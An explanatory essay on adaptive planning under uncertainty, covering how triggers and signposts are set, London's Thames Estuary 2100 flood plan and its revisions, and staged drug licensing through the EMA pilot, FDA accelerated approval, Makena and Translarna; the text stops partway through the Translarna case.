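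Floods make poor signposts for this reason, as the New Zealand guidance warned. Haasnoot and colleagues note in the 2013 paper that sea level, population and land use are easier for planners to follow because they change more gradually.

Planners also need several options that they can adopt in stages, and at least some of the measures should expire before the end of the planning period. The method is most useful when decisions have long-lasting effects and one choice makes others cheaper, more expensive or impossible. In their 2024 review, Haasnoot and colleagues add that the method is unsuitable where there is little uncertainty or only one option.

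### What a delay is worth

The case for starting small rests partly on money, and small changes in the assumptions can change which option is cheaper. In an invented example, a port can dredge a deep channel now for £100 million, or dredge a shallow one for £40 million and deepen it for another £100 million when ships start running aground. By then it will have built quays to suit the shallow channel, and altering them will cost £20 million. This is a transfer cost, the cost of moving from one measure to the next. Starting small therefore costs £160 million in total, but £120 million of that is spent later, and economists discount later spending because money not yet spent can earn a return in the meantime. Which option is cheaper depends on the discount rate and on how long the deepening can wait.

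| Discount rate | Shallow channel lasts | Transfer cost | Cost of starting small, in today's money | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 years | £20 million | £89 million | Start small |
| 1% | 30 years | £20 million | £129 million | Dredge deep now |
| 3% | 20 years | £20 million | £106 million | Dredge deep now |
| 3% | 20 years | None | £95 million | Start small |

The method's developers also found in their economic work that transfer costs can make a pathway significantly less attractive. The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate and on when the tipping point occurs.

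The table leaves out the best reason to wait, which is that the port may never need the deep channel. If there is an even chance of that, starting small costs £85 million on average in the second row and £73 million in the third, making it the cheaper choice in both. But the calculation needs a probability, and under deep uncertainty nobody can supply one that everyone accepts. Planners can still compare the routes in each possible future, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each future. The 2024 review found only five papers that used real options analysis, the standard technique for valuing flexibility.

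### Whose success, and who decides?

People who disagree about a plan's objective will also disagree about when to switch measures. For the IJsselmeer, Haasnoot and colleagues imagined three groups. One trusted the government to control the water, one put nature and equity first, and one relied on markets and technology. All three could accept using water more efficiently as a first step. The first group then wanted to manage water levels, the second wanted farmers to change their crops or move, and the third wanted better technology.

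Agreeing on a first step lets work begin, but it may only postpone the argument until the trigger is reached, when there is less time to settle it. On the Waas, shipping companies might be happy with dredging at public expense but much less happy when the next stage required them to buy new vessels. The developers acknowledge that a route may be robust for one party and not for another, and that designers of pathways have paid little attention to this. The 2024 review likewise finds that analysts often write pathways from the viewpoint of a single planner acting for everyone's good.

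Policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes a tipping point hard to define. Some planners therefore leave the thresholds vague too and settle only the order of the measures. This can keep a discussion going, but it doesn't produce a contingent rule, because nobody can tell when the next measure is due. Of the 238 papers in the review, 18 identified indicators to monitor and 13 also set values that would trigger action. The rest may still have helped people to think ahead, but most of this literature explores sequences without committing anyone to them.

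Vagueness can also cause legal trouble. US law allows agencies to write adaptive plans for water management, but courts have rejected such plans for not being specific enough about how the agencies would meet their legal duties, according to research cited in the review.

People who live with a plan may also doubt that its later stages will happen. In New Zealand's Hutt Valley, planners showed residents that they could spread flood measures over time. The residents asked instead for an early retreat from the river, because the money was available then and might not be later, and because they thought ending the uncertainty would be fairer to the people affected. In another case in the review, officials used their new understanding of uncertainty to justify a fixed plan, partly because they did not want to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce. Both groups had noticed that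 a map showing what a government should do in 2060 gives that government no reason to do it.

### Can anyone show that it works?

A planning method is harder to test than a drug. Haasnoot and colleagues repeat an older warning that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works. Even watching one plan for decades proves little unless a rival plan runs alongside it. A city has only one estuary, so it can't protect half with a pathway and half with a fixed plan to compare the flooding.

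Researchers therefore test their plans in simulated worlds such as the Waas. These tests can show that a plan is too expensive or that its trigger comes too late. They are weaker evidence of how a plan would cope with surprises, because the simulated futures vary only in ways the modellers thought to include. The IJsselmeer study was a first, tentative test of this kind. It relied on many simplifying assumptions, and its dates came largely from expert judgement.

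Evidence from practice is also thin. The 2024 review lists guidance documents and applications in many countries, and reports that the approach has made decision-makers more confident and drawn attention to options they had overlooked. The reviewers developed much of the method and drew partly on their own experience, so this is a sympathetic account. Even so, they found that few pathways had been fully implemented anywhere. They blame planning laws designed for fixed plans, officials who do not want to create uncertainty for developers, the appeal of quick profits, and short political terms.

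## How early must a trigger be set, and what has London's flood plan shown?

Officials have been carrying out London's pathway since 2012 and have checked it against events three times. Unlike the invented Waas, it therefore provides a record of what people did when the estuary, or their knowledge of it, changed. Judging that record requires calculating how early a trigger has to come.

### Working backwards from failure

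The council with the shrinking reservoir found its trigger by counting back from the level at which its taps would fail. For anything that rises at a steady rate, the calculation is:

trigger = tipping value − (rate × lead time) − safety margin

The rate multiplied by the lead time is how far the water will rise during planning and construction. (For something that falls, like a reservoir's level, planners add the last two terms instead of subtracting them.) Suppose a new tidal barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. Between 1990 and 2018 the sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year relative to the land, according to the Environment Agency. At that rate it would rise 11 centimetres in 30 years, and at 10 millimetres a year it would rise 30 centimetres. If the old barrier stops being adequate after a one-metre rise, work must begin when the sea has risen 89 centimetres at the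 slower rate or 70 at the faster one, before any safety margin.

The right trigger level depends on how fast the sea will rise during construction, which nobody has measured yet. The agency now plans around the highest of the national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100. The sea had risen only about 10 centimetres of that by 2018, so it would have to rise by nearly 13 millimetres a year, on average, for the rest of the century. Over a 30-year lead time that comes to 38 centimetres, more than three times what the recent rate suggests. A new projection therefore changes where the trigger should be set, even though the wall still fails at the same water level.

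The safety margin allows for delays in measurement and construction. London's officials check the estuary every five years, and at 10 millimetres a year the sea could rise by 5 centimetres between checks. Each year that construction overruns uses up another centimetre of the margin.

Some things grow by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount, as several measures of AI have done. If a quantity doubles every D months, the formula becomes:

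trigger = tipping value / 2^(lead time / D)

The exponent is the number of times the quantity will double while the work goes on. For example, mussels growing inside the town's new river pipe might double in weight every three months. If the pipe clogs at 800 kilograms and a filter takes 12 months to install, the mussels will double four times during the work, so the council must order the filter when they weigh 50 kilograms. If the filter takes 24 months, the trigger drops to about 3 kilograms. Doubling the lead time makes the trigger 16 times smaller, whereas with steady growth it would only double the gap needed between the trigger and the 800-kilogram limit.

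Mistakes about the growth rate also do more damage. If the mussels actually double every two months, and the council orders the 12-month filter at 50 kilograms as planned, the pipe clogs after eight months, four months before the filter arrives. Even at the expected growth rate, the council would have to order a 24-month filter when there were only 3 kilograms of mussels in a long pipe. Those would be hard to notice, so it would do better to order that filter immediately than to wait for a trigger.

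### Timely and reliable signals

Haasnoot and colleagues, in their work on Dutch rivers, say a signal should be both timely and reliable. A timely signal appears early enough to leave the full lead time. A reliable one seldom gives a false alarm or misses a real change. It is hard to have both because a reliable signal requires years of data.

Suppose the average sea level in each year varies around its long-term trend with a standard deviation, σ, of 3 centimetres (an invented figure), and each year's deviation is independent of the last. Fitting a straight line to n years of readings then gives an estimate of the rate of rise with a standard error of about σ√(12/n³). The true rate should lie within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time.

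| Years of readings | Standard error (mm a year) | Likely range if the estimate is 3.6 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | −3.0 to 10.2 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 0.0 to 7.2 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 2.3 to 4.9 |

After ten years the analyst can't be sure that the sea is rising at all. She has a fairly good estimate after 30 years, but by then she has waited as long as it takes to build a barrier.

London's reviewers faced this problem. The Environment Agency reported in 2016 that the plan's first review had put sea level rise at Southend at about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. The next review used the years from 1990 to 2018 and got 3.6 millimetres a year. This does not necessarily mean that the rise had slowed, because with the noise assumed in the table, an estimate from 15 years of readings could easily be wrong by a few millimetres a year in either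 direction.

A policy's own target can be an even worse signpost. London aims to withstand a storm tide that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year. The chance of at least one such tide in 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If rising seas doubled the yearly chance of that water level to one in 500, the 30-year chance would still be only about 6%. In either case, 30 years would probably pass without such a tide, and a planner who waited for the defences to fail would learn almost nothing about the change in risk until they did. A gradual signpost such as the average sea level is more useful, because planners can calculate from it how the extremes have shifted.

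A signpost must still measure something related to the danger. The agency found that 93% of the flows it analysed on the Thames and its tributaries had increased across 30 years of data, but it could not tell whether this was chance or a lasting change. The persistent recent increases it did find were usually in low flows, such as those in summer, which do not directly affect flooding.

### London's thresholds

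The Thames Barrier protects the land upstream from storm tides, so the walls there only have to hold back ordinary high tides. Staff close the barrier when they expect a tide to overtop those walls. The walls downstream have to withstand storm tides without the barrier's protection. The plan therefore uses a different threshold for each part of the system.

The limit for the downstream walls is a thousand-year water level of 5.24 metres at Southend. For the Thames Barrier, it is a thousand-year level of 6.5 metres at the barrier. The limit for the upstream walls depends on how often the barrier has to close, which the Environment Agency wants to keep to an average of 50 times a year. More closures would leave engineers too little time for maintenance, making the barrier less reliable. They would also hold up shipping and, the agency notes, affect water quality upstream. Higher walls upstream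 would let staff leave the gates open on more high tides.

The number of closures in a single year is a poor guide to the average. Between 1982 and mid-2020, the Thames Barrier closed more than ten times in only three of those years, with 24 closures in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14. During that last year, Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that closures had exceeded the limit for the first time and that the mayor, Boris Johnson, wanted a review of London's flood plans.

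If the plan had tied an automatic trigger to a single year's total, London might have started raising miles of wall because of one very wet winter. The average for the ten years to mid-2014 was far below the limit. It cannot have been above 14, because no other year after 2003 had more than ten closures. In 2021 the agency still found no statistically significant increase in closures.

The agency instead predicts when the average will reach 50, using the average height of spring tides, the highest tides in the regular cycle. Brand and Haigh, of the agency and the University of Southampton, also worked on a computer model that projects how often the barrier will close in a range of simulated futures. The agency used the results in setting the plan's deadlines.

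Better weather forecasting can also delay the need to raise the walls. Staff must decide whether to close the gates before the tide arrives, and when they are unsure they close them as a precaution. The plan assumes that by 2040 every high-tide forecast will be accurate to within 20 centimetres. Almost all forecasts were that accurate in the five years before the 2021 review. If forecasters miss the 2040 target, false alarms will take up more of the 50 closures and the agency may have to bring the upstream work forward.

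### What officials changed, and why

The Environment Agency finished its first full revision of the plan in 2023. The table compares the new dates with the original ones, drawing on the 2021 review and the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Action | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the future barrier option | 2050 | 2040 |
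| Raise upstream defences, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen barrier option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise downstream defences, second stage | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |

The required heights stayed the same. Some downstream walls must rise by 30 to 60 centimetres in the first stage, and some upstream walls by about 50.

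The 2021 review had given two reasons to expect an earlier upstream deadline. Projected sea level was higher, and a new estimate of existing spring tide levels was above the figure in the original plan. Downstream, the new estimate of the existing thousand-year tide was lower than the old one, which by itself would have allowed a later deadline. The agency also considered other studies and kept the date at 2040. Correcting an estimate of current tide levels can move a deadline by years, even if the sea rises exactly as predicted.

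The agency brought the barrier decision forward by ten years for a different reason: to allow enough time for planning and approval. It still expects to need the new option by 2070. The downstream walls also need a longer lead time than the original planners thought. If those walls must be ready by 2040 and planning takes 10 to 15 years, planning has to start between 2025 and 2030, even before allowing any time for construction. Under the old assumption, it could have waited until 2035. If the sea level rises by 10 millimetres a year, allowing for the extra planning time has the same effect as setting the trigger 5 to 10 centimetres lower.

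All of these changes came from scheduled reviews rather than gauge readings. In the reviews, officials commissioned studies, consulted their partners and published new dates. The agency had intended to publish the revised plan in 2022 but published it in April 2023. The delay did little harm when the nearest construction deadline was 17 years away, but a faster-moving problem would leave less time for such delays.

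A conventional plan with a ten-year review might have produced the same new dates. The advantage of a pathway is clearer in the choice of barrier. In 2012 the agency favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. The review found that the costs and benefits of the options were now much closer, and the agency decided to keep all seven options open until 2040. It could do this at little cost by revising the plan, because work hadn't started on either of the favoured options.

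Holding land for the options costs more, because the agency needs rights to the sites for all of them until it chooses, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. It has marked out search areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend. Three of the seven options include a second set of gates and locks. The agency says it cannot justify these on current projections, though it expects London to need them by 2120 whatever it builds first.

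The expected cost of the whole plan has also risen by about 50% since 2012, to £16.2 billion for 2023 to 2100. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* attributes the increase to inflation, a better understanding of the existing defences, and their faster-than-expected deterioration.

This deterioration is the closest the reviews come to showing a monitored value crossing its threshold. The agency wants at least 98% of the fixed defences to meet their target condition, but the share fell from 98.6% at the five-year review to 97.5% at the next one. The response was to prioritise repairs to the substandard defences, which was sensible but a much smaller step than changing to another pathway.

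The Netherlands relies on expert judgement in a similar way. Its Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, has a group of experts who look each year for signals that it may need to change its strategy. When new research suggested that the Antarctic ice sheet might raise sea levels faster than the programme had assumed, the government started a research programme on sea-level rise in 2019 as a next step, rather than raising the dikes.

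New Zealand's national guidance has recommended pathways to coastal councils since 2017, and it gives residents a larger part in setting triggers. A trigger based on how often a road floods is easy for residents to understand and hard for a council to ignore. But it may give less warning than a tide gauge, because work starts only after flooding has become a nuisance. Neither country's experience shows how often officials act when a trigger is met. The 2024 review by Haasnoot and colleagues can't show this either, because few of the papers it covered set trigger values.

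### Who has to raise the walls?

Most of the walls covered by London's deadlines belong to someone other than the agency. The agency monitors more than 3,000 fixed defences but is responsible for maintaining only 12% of them, or 39% by length. Landowners and other organisations maintain the rest. Many of them own a stretch of riverbank because they bought the building behind it, and may not have thought as far ahead as 2050.

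The strongest legal power over them comes from an 1879 act. If an owner along the London stretch of the river fails to keep a defence at the specified level and in good condition, the act lets the agency do the work and recover the cost. It covers the south bank from Teddington Lock to the River Darent, and the north bank from Teddington to just short of Barking Creek. Elsewhere, the agency has no express power to make owners complete maintenance, though it can ask them to contribute to the cost. It may also repair a defence in very poor condition, but has no duty to.

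The owners are therefore under more legal pressure than the agency is. If an owner in London ignores a deadline, the agency may do the work and bill the owner, but only if it chooses to and can pay for the work first. Government grants will not cover everything the plan needs, and they require the agency to secure contributions from those who benefit from the defences. In 2023, more than a decade into the plan, nobody had settled who would pay for its largest item, a new barrier. The agency promised that year to produce an investment strategy by 2025 that would close the funding gap, propose how to pay for the barrier and outline everyone's legal responsibilities.

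Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that strengthening the upstream walls means reaching agreement with a great many landowners, and that some people inside the agency doubt this is feasible. If they are right, the barrier will have to close more often, because the walls and the gates both protect against flooding.

### A barrier that may wear out early

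The Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its online collection of documents on the plan, on 6 August 2026. About two weeks later, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The officials said staff were closing the gates more often than expected. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion, more than the agency's published estimate for the entire plan.

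With a 30-year lead time, a barrier needed by 2070 requires a decision by 2040, which is the official deadline. If the barrier is needed by 2060, the decision is due by 2030, and if it is needed by 2050, the deadline passed in 2020. The agency intends to reassess all the options by 2030, but the next full update of the plan is not due until around 2033. Reviews every ten years work well when a deadline moves from 2065 to 2050, but they could be too slow for the barrier decision.

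The claim is not yet firm, because it comes from unnamed officials through a single newspaper report, and the published plan still gives 2070. Caroline Douglass, the agency's director for flood risk, told the newspaper only that the agency was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. The newspaper also reported a forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035, far above the level in the 2021 review. If that is right, the upstream walls, which are supposed to keep closures below the limit, will be ready 15 years too late. But the forecast may include closures for river floods, which the agency plans to phase out by 2035.

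The main threshold, 6.5 metres, was also designed to show when the barrier will be too low, whereas the officials were worried that it would become too worn. The tipping point is whichever happens first. The plan does monitor closures and reliability, and in 2021 the agency found that the major barriers' mechanical and electrical systems were still highly reliable. But there is no single agreed level of wear at which London must start building a new barrier, so officials have to judge when the wear is too great.

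Ending the barrier's closures for river floods will be a harder test of commitment than anything in the plan so far. The barrier was built to stop tides, but over several decades the Environment Agency has also come to use it when heavy rain swells the river in west London. Closing the gates at low tide leaves more room for the river water. Each closure helps the people living there, but together the closures wear out the barrier and leave less time for maintenance. The agency says that if this continues, the barrier will not remain reliable enough to stop tides through to 2070.

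It has therefore given west London notice and promised to work with residents on other ways to manage the risk. But on a wet night in 2036, the gates will still work and the homes at risk will be easy to see. One more closure will do very little damage to the gates, and its effects will fall on other Londoners decades later. The government in Kydland and Prescott's example was in much the same position when it built levees.

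## What happened when drugs were licensed in stages?

Drug regulators face the same problem as west London whenever they try to withdraw a medicine that people are already taking. Under the conventional system, they hope to avoid withdrawals. A company runs large trials, the regulator approves or rejects the drug, and after approval doctors may prescribe it more or less as they like, even to patients unlike those in the trials. Adaptive licensing replaces this single decision with several. Some patients get the drug sooner, and in return the regulator must be ready to withdraw it.

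Hans-Georg Eichler, senior medical officer of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and his colleagues set out the idea in *Adaptive licensing* (2012). *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) describes the changes it would require. The first licence usually covers a small group of people with a serious disease and no good treatment. Before it is granted, everyone involved agrees on which studies will follow, and the regulator later reconsiders, at planned points, who may have the drug.

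| | Single approval | Adaptive licensing |
|---|---|---|
| First patients | As broad a group as the company can justify | A small group likely to benefit |
| Evidence before the first licence | Mostly large randomised trials | Often smaller trials |
| Evidence afterwards | Companies and regulators plan little of it in advance | Trials and patient records, under a plan agreed beforehand |
| Insurers | Decide after the regulator has finished | Help to plan the studies from the start |
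| Prescribing | Doctors are nearly free to go beyond the licence | Regulators and insurers try to keep doctors within it |

The early trials often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Tumour shrinkage, for instance, may stand in for longer life.

Eichler and colleagues base much of their case on what they call the treatment window of opportunity, which runs from diagnosis to the point where treatment can no longer help. If 1,000 people a year develop a disease, about 1,000 a year reach the end of their window, whether it lasts six months or thirty years. Each year of delay therefore means about 1,000 patients miss their chance of being helped, so the slow progression of a disease doesn't justify taking longer to decide.

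They also argue that large trials are becoming impossible for some drugs. Ivacaftor, a treatment for cystic fibrosis, acts on a protein whose gene has more than 1,900 known mutations, and it may work differently on each. Some mutations are so rare that a company could never find enough people with them to fill a trial. Alzheimer's disease has plenty of patients, but treatment may have to start 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear, and few companies would pay for a trial that long.

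Eichler and colleagues accept that none of this helps patients if the drug doesn't work, and say that any extra uncertainty must be temporary. They want a timetable for resolving it, and regulators with both the power and the political will to withdraw a drug that disappoints.

An invented example shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose 1,000 patients a year could take a new drug that has an even chance of working. Each year's patients gain 200 years of life between them if it works, and lose 100 to side effects and missed alternatives if it doesn't. A proper trial takes three years. Compared with waiting for the trial, licensing the drug now gains 600 years of life if it works and loses 300 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 150. But if the regulator needs another three years to withdraw a failed drug, the loss doubles to 600 and the average gain is zero. If withdrawal takes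 any longer, patients would be better off on average waiting for the trial.

### A pilot without a licence

EMA began a pilot of the idea in March 2014 and reported the results in August 2016. Companies with a drug in development could discuss a staged plan early on with regulators, patients and health technology assessment bodies, which advise health systems on whether a drug is worth paying for. The pilot created no new legal route to the market. In its press release on the results, *Adaptive pathways*, EMA stressed that companies would use existing kinds of licence and that it would still grant one only if benefits outweighed risks for the patients concerned.

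Companies sent in 62 applications, according to EMA's *Final report on the adaptive pathways pilot* (2016). *EMA to Continue Adaptive Pathways Program as Pilot Ends* (Brennan, 2016) gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Application | 62 |
| Short first meeting with regulators | 20 |
| In-depth meeting that included other parties | 18 |
| Formal advice on the development plan | 7 |

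Most of the rejected proposals did not meet the entry criteria, and the agency told those companies to develop their drugs in the traditional way. To qualify, a company needed a plan for building up evidence in steps, a way to involve the assessment bodies, and a use for "real-world data" (data from sources other than randomised trials, such as patient registries and health records).

Meeting the criteria did not guarantee a staged plan either. Fierce Biotech's *EMA keeps adaptive approval pathway open after 2-year pilot project* quotes the agency as explaining that the parties could agree on a plan only when a reliable surrogate endpoint existed, they could clearly identify the first patients, and they trusted the company to collect long-term data after licensing. Few drugs met all of these conditions, even among those that companies had picked for staged licensing.

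The companies behind the seven remaining drugs got advice on study design, a step that comes long before a licence. None of the pilot's drugs had reached the market when it closed. The pilot therefore tested whether regulators and companies could agree on a staged plan, but gave no evidence on whether they would follow one.

### The critics and the agency

Nine professors of medicine and related fields wrote to the agency in May 2016 to question the whole idea. That August, four of them joined the sociologist Courtney Davis in a longer critique, *“Adaptive pathways” to drug authorisation* (Davis, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016). It argued that the plan depends on several things going right after a drug is licensed, and that experience gives little reason to expect they will.

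Nearly half of the drugs that get through mid-stage trials fail in the large final ones, mostly because they turn out to be unsafe or ineffective. Davis and colleagues concluded that a drug licensed on mid-stage results has about a 50:50 chance of being a bad one. The risk is probably lower for the drugs a regulator would actually choose, since it could pick those with the most striking early results. In *Adaptive pathways* (2016), its reply to the professors' letter in June, EMA said it was trying to do this and "pick the winners".

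The critics also objected to relying on real-world data. Patients who take a drug often differ from those who don't in ways that records don't capture, and Davis and colleagues reported that the resulting bias is on average larger than the effect being measured. Observational studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against heart attacks and dementia, until randomised trials overturned both findings. More than a dozen observational studies of whether pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, causes bladder cancer had produced conflicting results. Davis and colleagues also expected companies to cite such data when it was favourable and call it unreliable when it wasn't.

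Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses drugs for the country's health system, found support for this worry in the pilot's results. All 18 proposals in the in-depth meetings included real-world data, but IQWiG's *Adaptive pathways* (2016) pointed out that the European Medicines Agency had itself called most of the plans vague about why the companies wanted it. IQWiG also complained that the agency offered no better plan and withheld the details of the seven surviving proposals as business secrets. BioCentury's *EMA responds to IQWiG criticism of adaptive pathway* (2016) reports the agency's reply that the pilot was meant for learning. That is a fair defence of a pilot but a weak argument for continuing with the method, as the agency then did. Fierce Biotech's *National agency pushback against EMA fast track continues* reports that IQWiG's deputy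 director, Stefan Lange, told Reuters he feared early approval on reduced data would become the norm.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether companies keep their promises to run further studies after approval. The professors wrote that they do not. The agency rejected this, citing research it had led in 2011 that found compliance "generally very good". Davis and colleagues replied with newer research on EU drugs approved under conditions, which found that confirmatory studies took a median of four years and that half finished only after substantial delays. Both sides could be right, because a company that finishes its study late has still complied.

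Davis and colleagues used the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline to illustrate the possible consequences of a slow study. The agency approved it in 2014 on a surrogate endpoint, although deaths in the trial had been five times as common among patients who took the drug. The company had until 2022 to report whether it increased the risk of death.

The agency conceded that doctors had sometimes ignored warnings, but said that well-designed risk management plans could work and that an EU law in force since 2012 had made regulators much faster to react. The company's study plan would also be legally binding. Davis and colleagues blamed a culture in which regulators tolerated harmful drugs even when the benefits were marginal. They doubted that a lack of powers had ever been the main problem.

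Such a plan requires the company to run the later studies, but it doesn't require anyone to say beforehand which result would end the licence. In the terms of the reservoir rule, the signpost is the outcome of those studies and the declaring body is the regulator, but there is usually no trigger.

### Late trials

Two older kinds of approval have a longer record. Under US accelerated approval, which began in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease on a surrogate endpoint and require a confirmatory trial to show that the drug benefits patients. The EU's conditional marketing authorisation has worked similarly since 2006. Eichler and colleagues regard the EU scheme as close to adaptive licensing in spirit, though narrower.

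A US approval stands until the FDA withdraws it or the company gives it up, whereas an EU conditional authorisation expires each year unless someone renews it. This makes the EU authorisation an example of what Kamin calls a "loud alarm".

In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that the FDA's main drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and that 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and for four the delay ranged from more than five years to nearly twelve. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

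The 35 late cases are a third of the approvals with unfinished trials but only about 13% of all 278 approvals, though people often quote these figures as showing that a third of the trials are late. The count also leaves out every trial that finished late before 2022, and many of the unfinished trials had not yet reached their due date, so it doesn't show how often companies meet their deadlines.

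Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who work for the drug company Amgen, judge the same three decades more favourably in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. They call the programme largely successful because the FDA had converted half of the approvals into ordinary ones, in a median time of 3.2 years. These figures are a reasonable measure of whether companies and regulators finish the process, but not of whether patients were better off, because the FDA can convert an approval based on another surrogate endpoint.

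### Did the cancer drugs help?

Researchers have studied this most closely in cancer, which accounts for most accelerated approvals. A team led by Ian Liu followed 46 cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use, for more than five years and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. The table combines summaries of those results from RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, and Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024).

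| Outcome | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Converted: patients lived longer, with better quality of life | 7 |
| Converted: patients lived longer only | 7 |
| Converted: better quality of life only | 6 |
| Converted without either benefit | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Trials still unfinished | 7 |

So 20 of the 46, or 43%, had shown a benefit that a patient would notice. Nine of the drugs that "passed", almost a third, had not. Those nine may still be useful, since a drug that delays tumour growth may have benefits that a trial was too small or too short to detect. But many of these drugs had first been approved on that kind of evidence, delayed tumour growth, and the confirmatory trial was supposed to add to it.

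Withdrawal seems to have become faster. In the same data, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Part of this fall is bound to come from the data ending in 2023, when drugs approved in 2017 had been on the market for only about six years. Any withdrawn after that will raise the 2017 figure.

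Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, traced 167 cancer approvals made between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, 19% had been withdrawn, and 20% remained under accelerated approval. The trials behind the original approvals had a median of only 130 patients, and about two-thirds had no comparison group.

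Tibau and colleagues also scored how much each drug appeared to help patients at the time of approval, using a scale developed by European cancer specialists. Two-thirds of the drugs they scored were rated low, and these had more than four times the odds of later withdrawal. Regulators could therefore have known at the time of approval which decisions were most likely to need reversing.

The speed of a confirmatory trial also gives some information about the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers the same approvals, reports a median of 2.3 years to convert a drug to full approval when its confirmatory trial showed a high benefit, and 3.9 years for the others. Companies have good reason to finish trials quickly when they expect good results, and large effects also show up sooner. A regulator could treat a late trial as a mild warning about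 the drug, as well as a breach of the timetable.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates how Medicare patients' survival and spending would have differed if they had waited for the confirmatory trials. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of these patients received a drug early. About 45% of them got one that lengthens life, and 17% got one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added about 76,000 years of life at an extra cost of $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per added year.

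Three approvals, for two lung cancer uses and one melanoma use, produced 68% of the gain. Each year of life gained cost about $26,000 in melanoma and $4.5 million in breast cancer. These estimates come from a simple model that extends survival curves beyond the trials. When a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers credited it to one that lengthens life. Even so, most of the benefit clearly came from a few excellent drugs, and a stricter programme that still approved them would have kept most of it for much less money. That would have been difficult, because regulators would have had to recognise those drugs early.

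### Makena

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In the main trial of 463 women, 37% of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The trial had not shown that the babies were healthier, so the FDA used the timing of birth as a proxy for the child's health.

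The confirmatory trial had already begun. But once American women could get Makena from their doctors, few wanted to join and take a one-in-three chance of receiving a placebo. The organisers recruited mostly abroad, especially in Russia and Ukraine, and took until 2018 to enrol about 1,700 women, roughly a quarter of them American. The results came out in 2019. About 11% of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies did no better with the drug.

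That October a panel of outside advisers voted 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, held in October 2022. The company, by then Covis Pharma, argued that the women in the new trial had been at lower risk than those in the original one. It offered to limit Makena to the women at highest risk while it ran another study. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. In March 2023 Covis agreed to give up the approval but asked for several months to wind down. The FDA ended the approval on 6 April, with immediate effect.

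Finding out that Makena apparently didn't work took eight years, and withdrawing it took another four. In the invented example, three extra years were enough to eliminate the value of licensing early.

Makena's approval was one of three that worried the HHS inspector general in a later review of 24 accelerated approvals, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reports that the FDA granted all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. The inspectors found that officials had followed a consistent approach for the other 21.

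### Translarna

Europe's annual renewals should have made it easier to take a drug off the market. Translarna treats boys whose Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, is caused by a particular kind of mutation. EMA's scientific committee rejected the drug in January 2014 but recommended it in May, after the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, asked it to reconsider. The European Commission, which takes the legal decision, granted a conditional authorisation at the end of July.

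PTC had to complete a second trial, which measured how far boys could walk in six minutes. The 2015 results showed a difference between the drug and the placebo that was too small to rule out chance. The committee kept the authorisation going and asked for a third trial. Its results, released in 2022, also missed the main target, which was to show an effect in the boys PTC had picked beforehand as most likely to show one. Among all the boys in the trial, those on Translarna did somewhat better than those on placebo.

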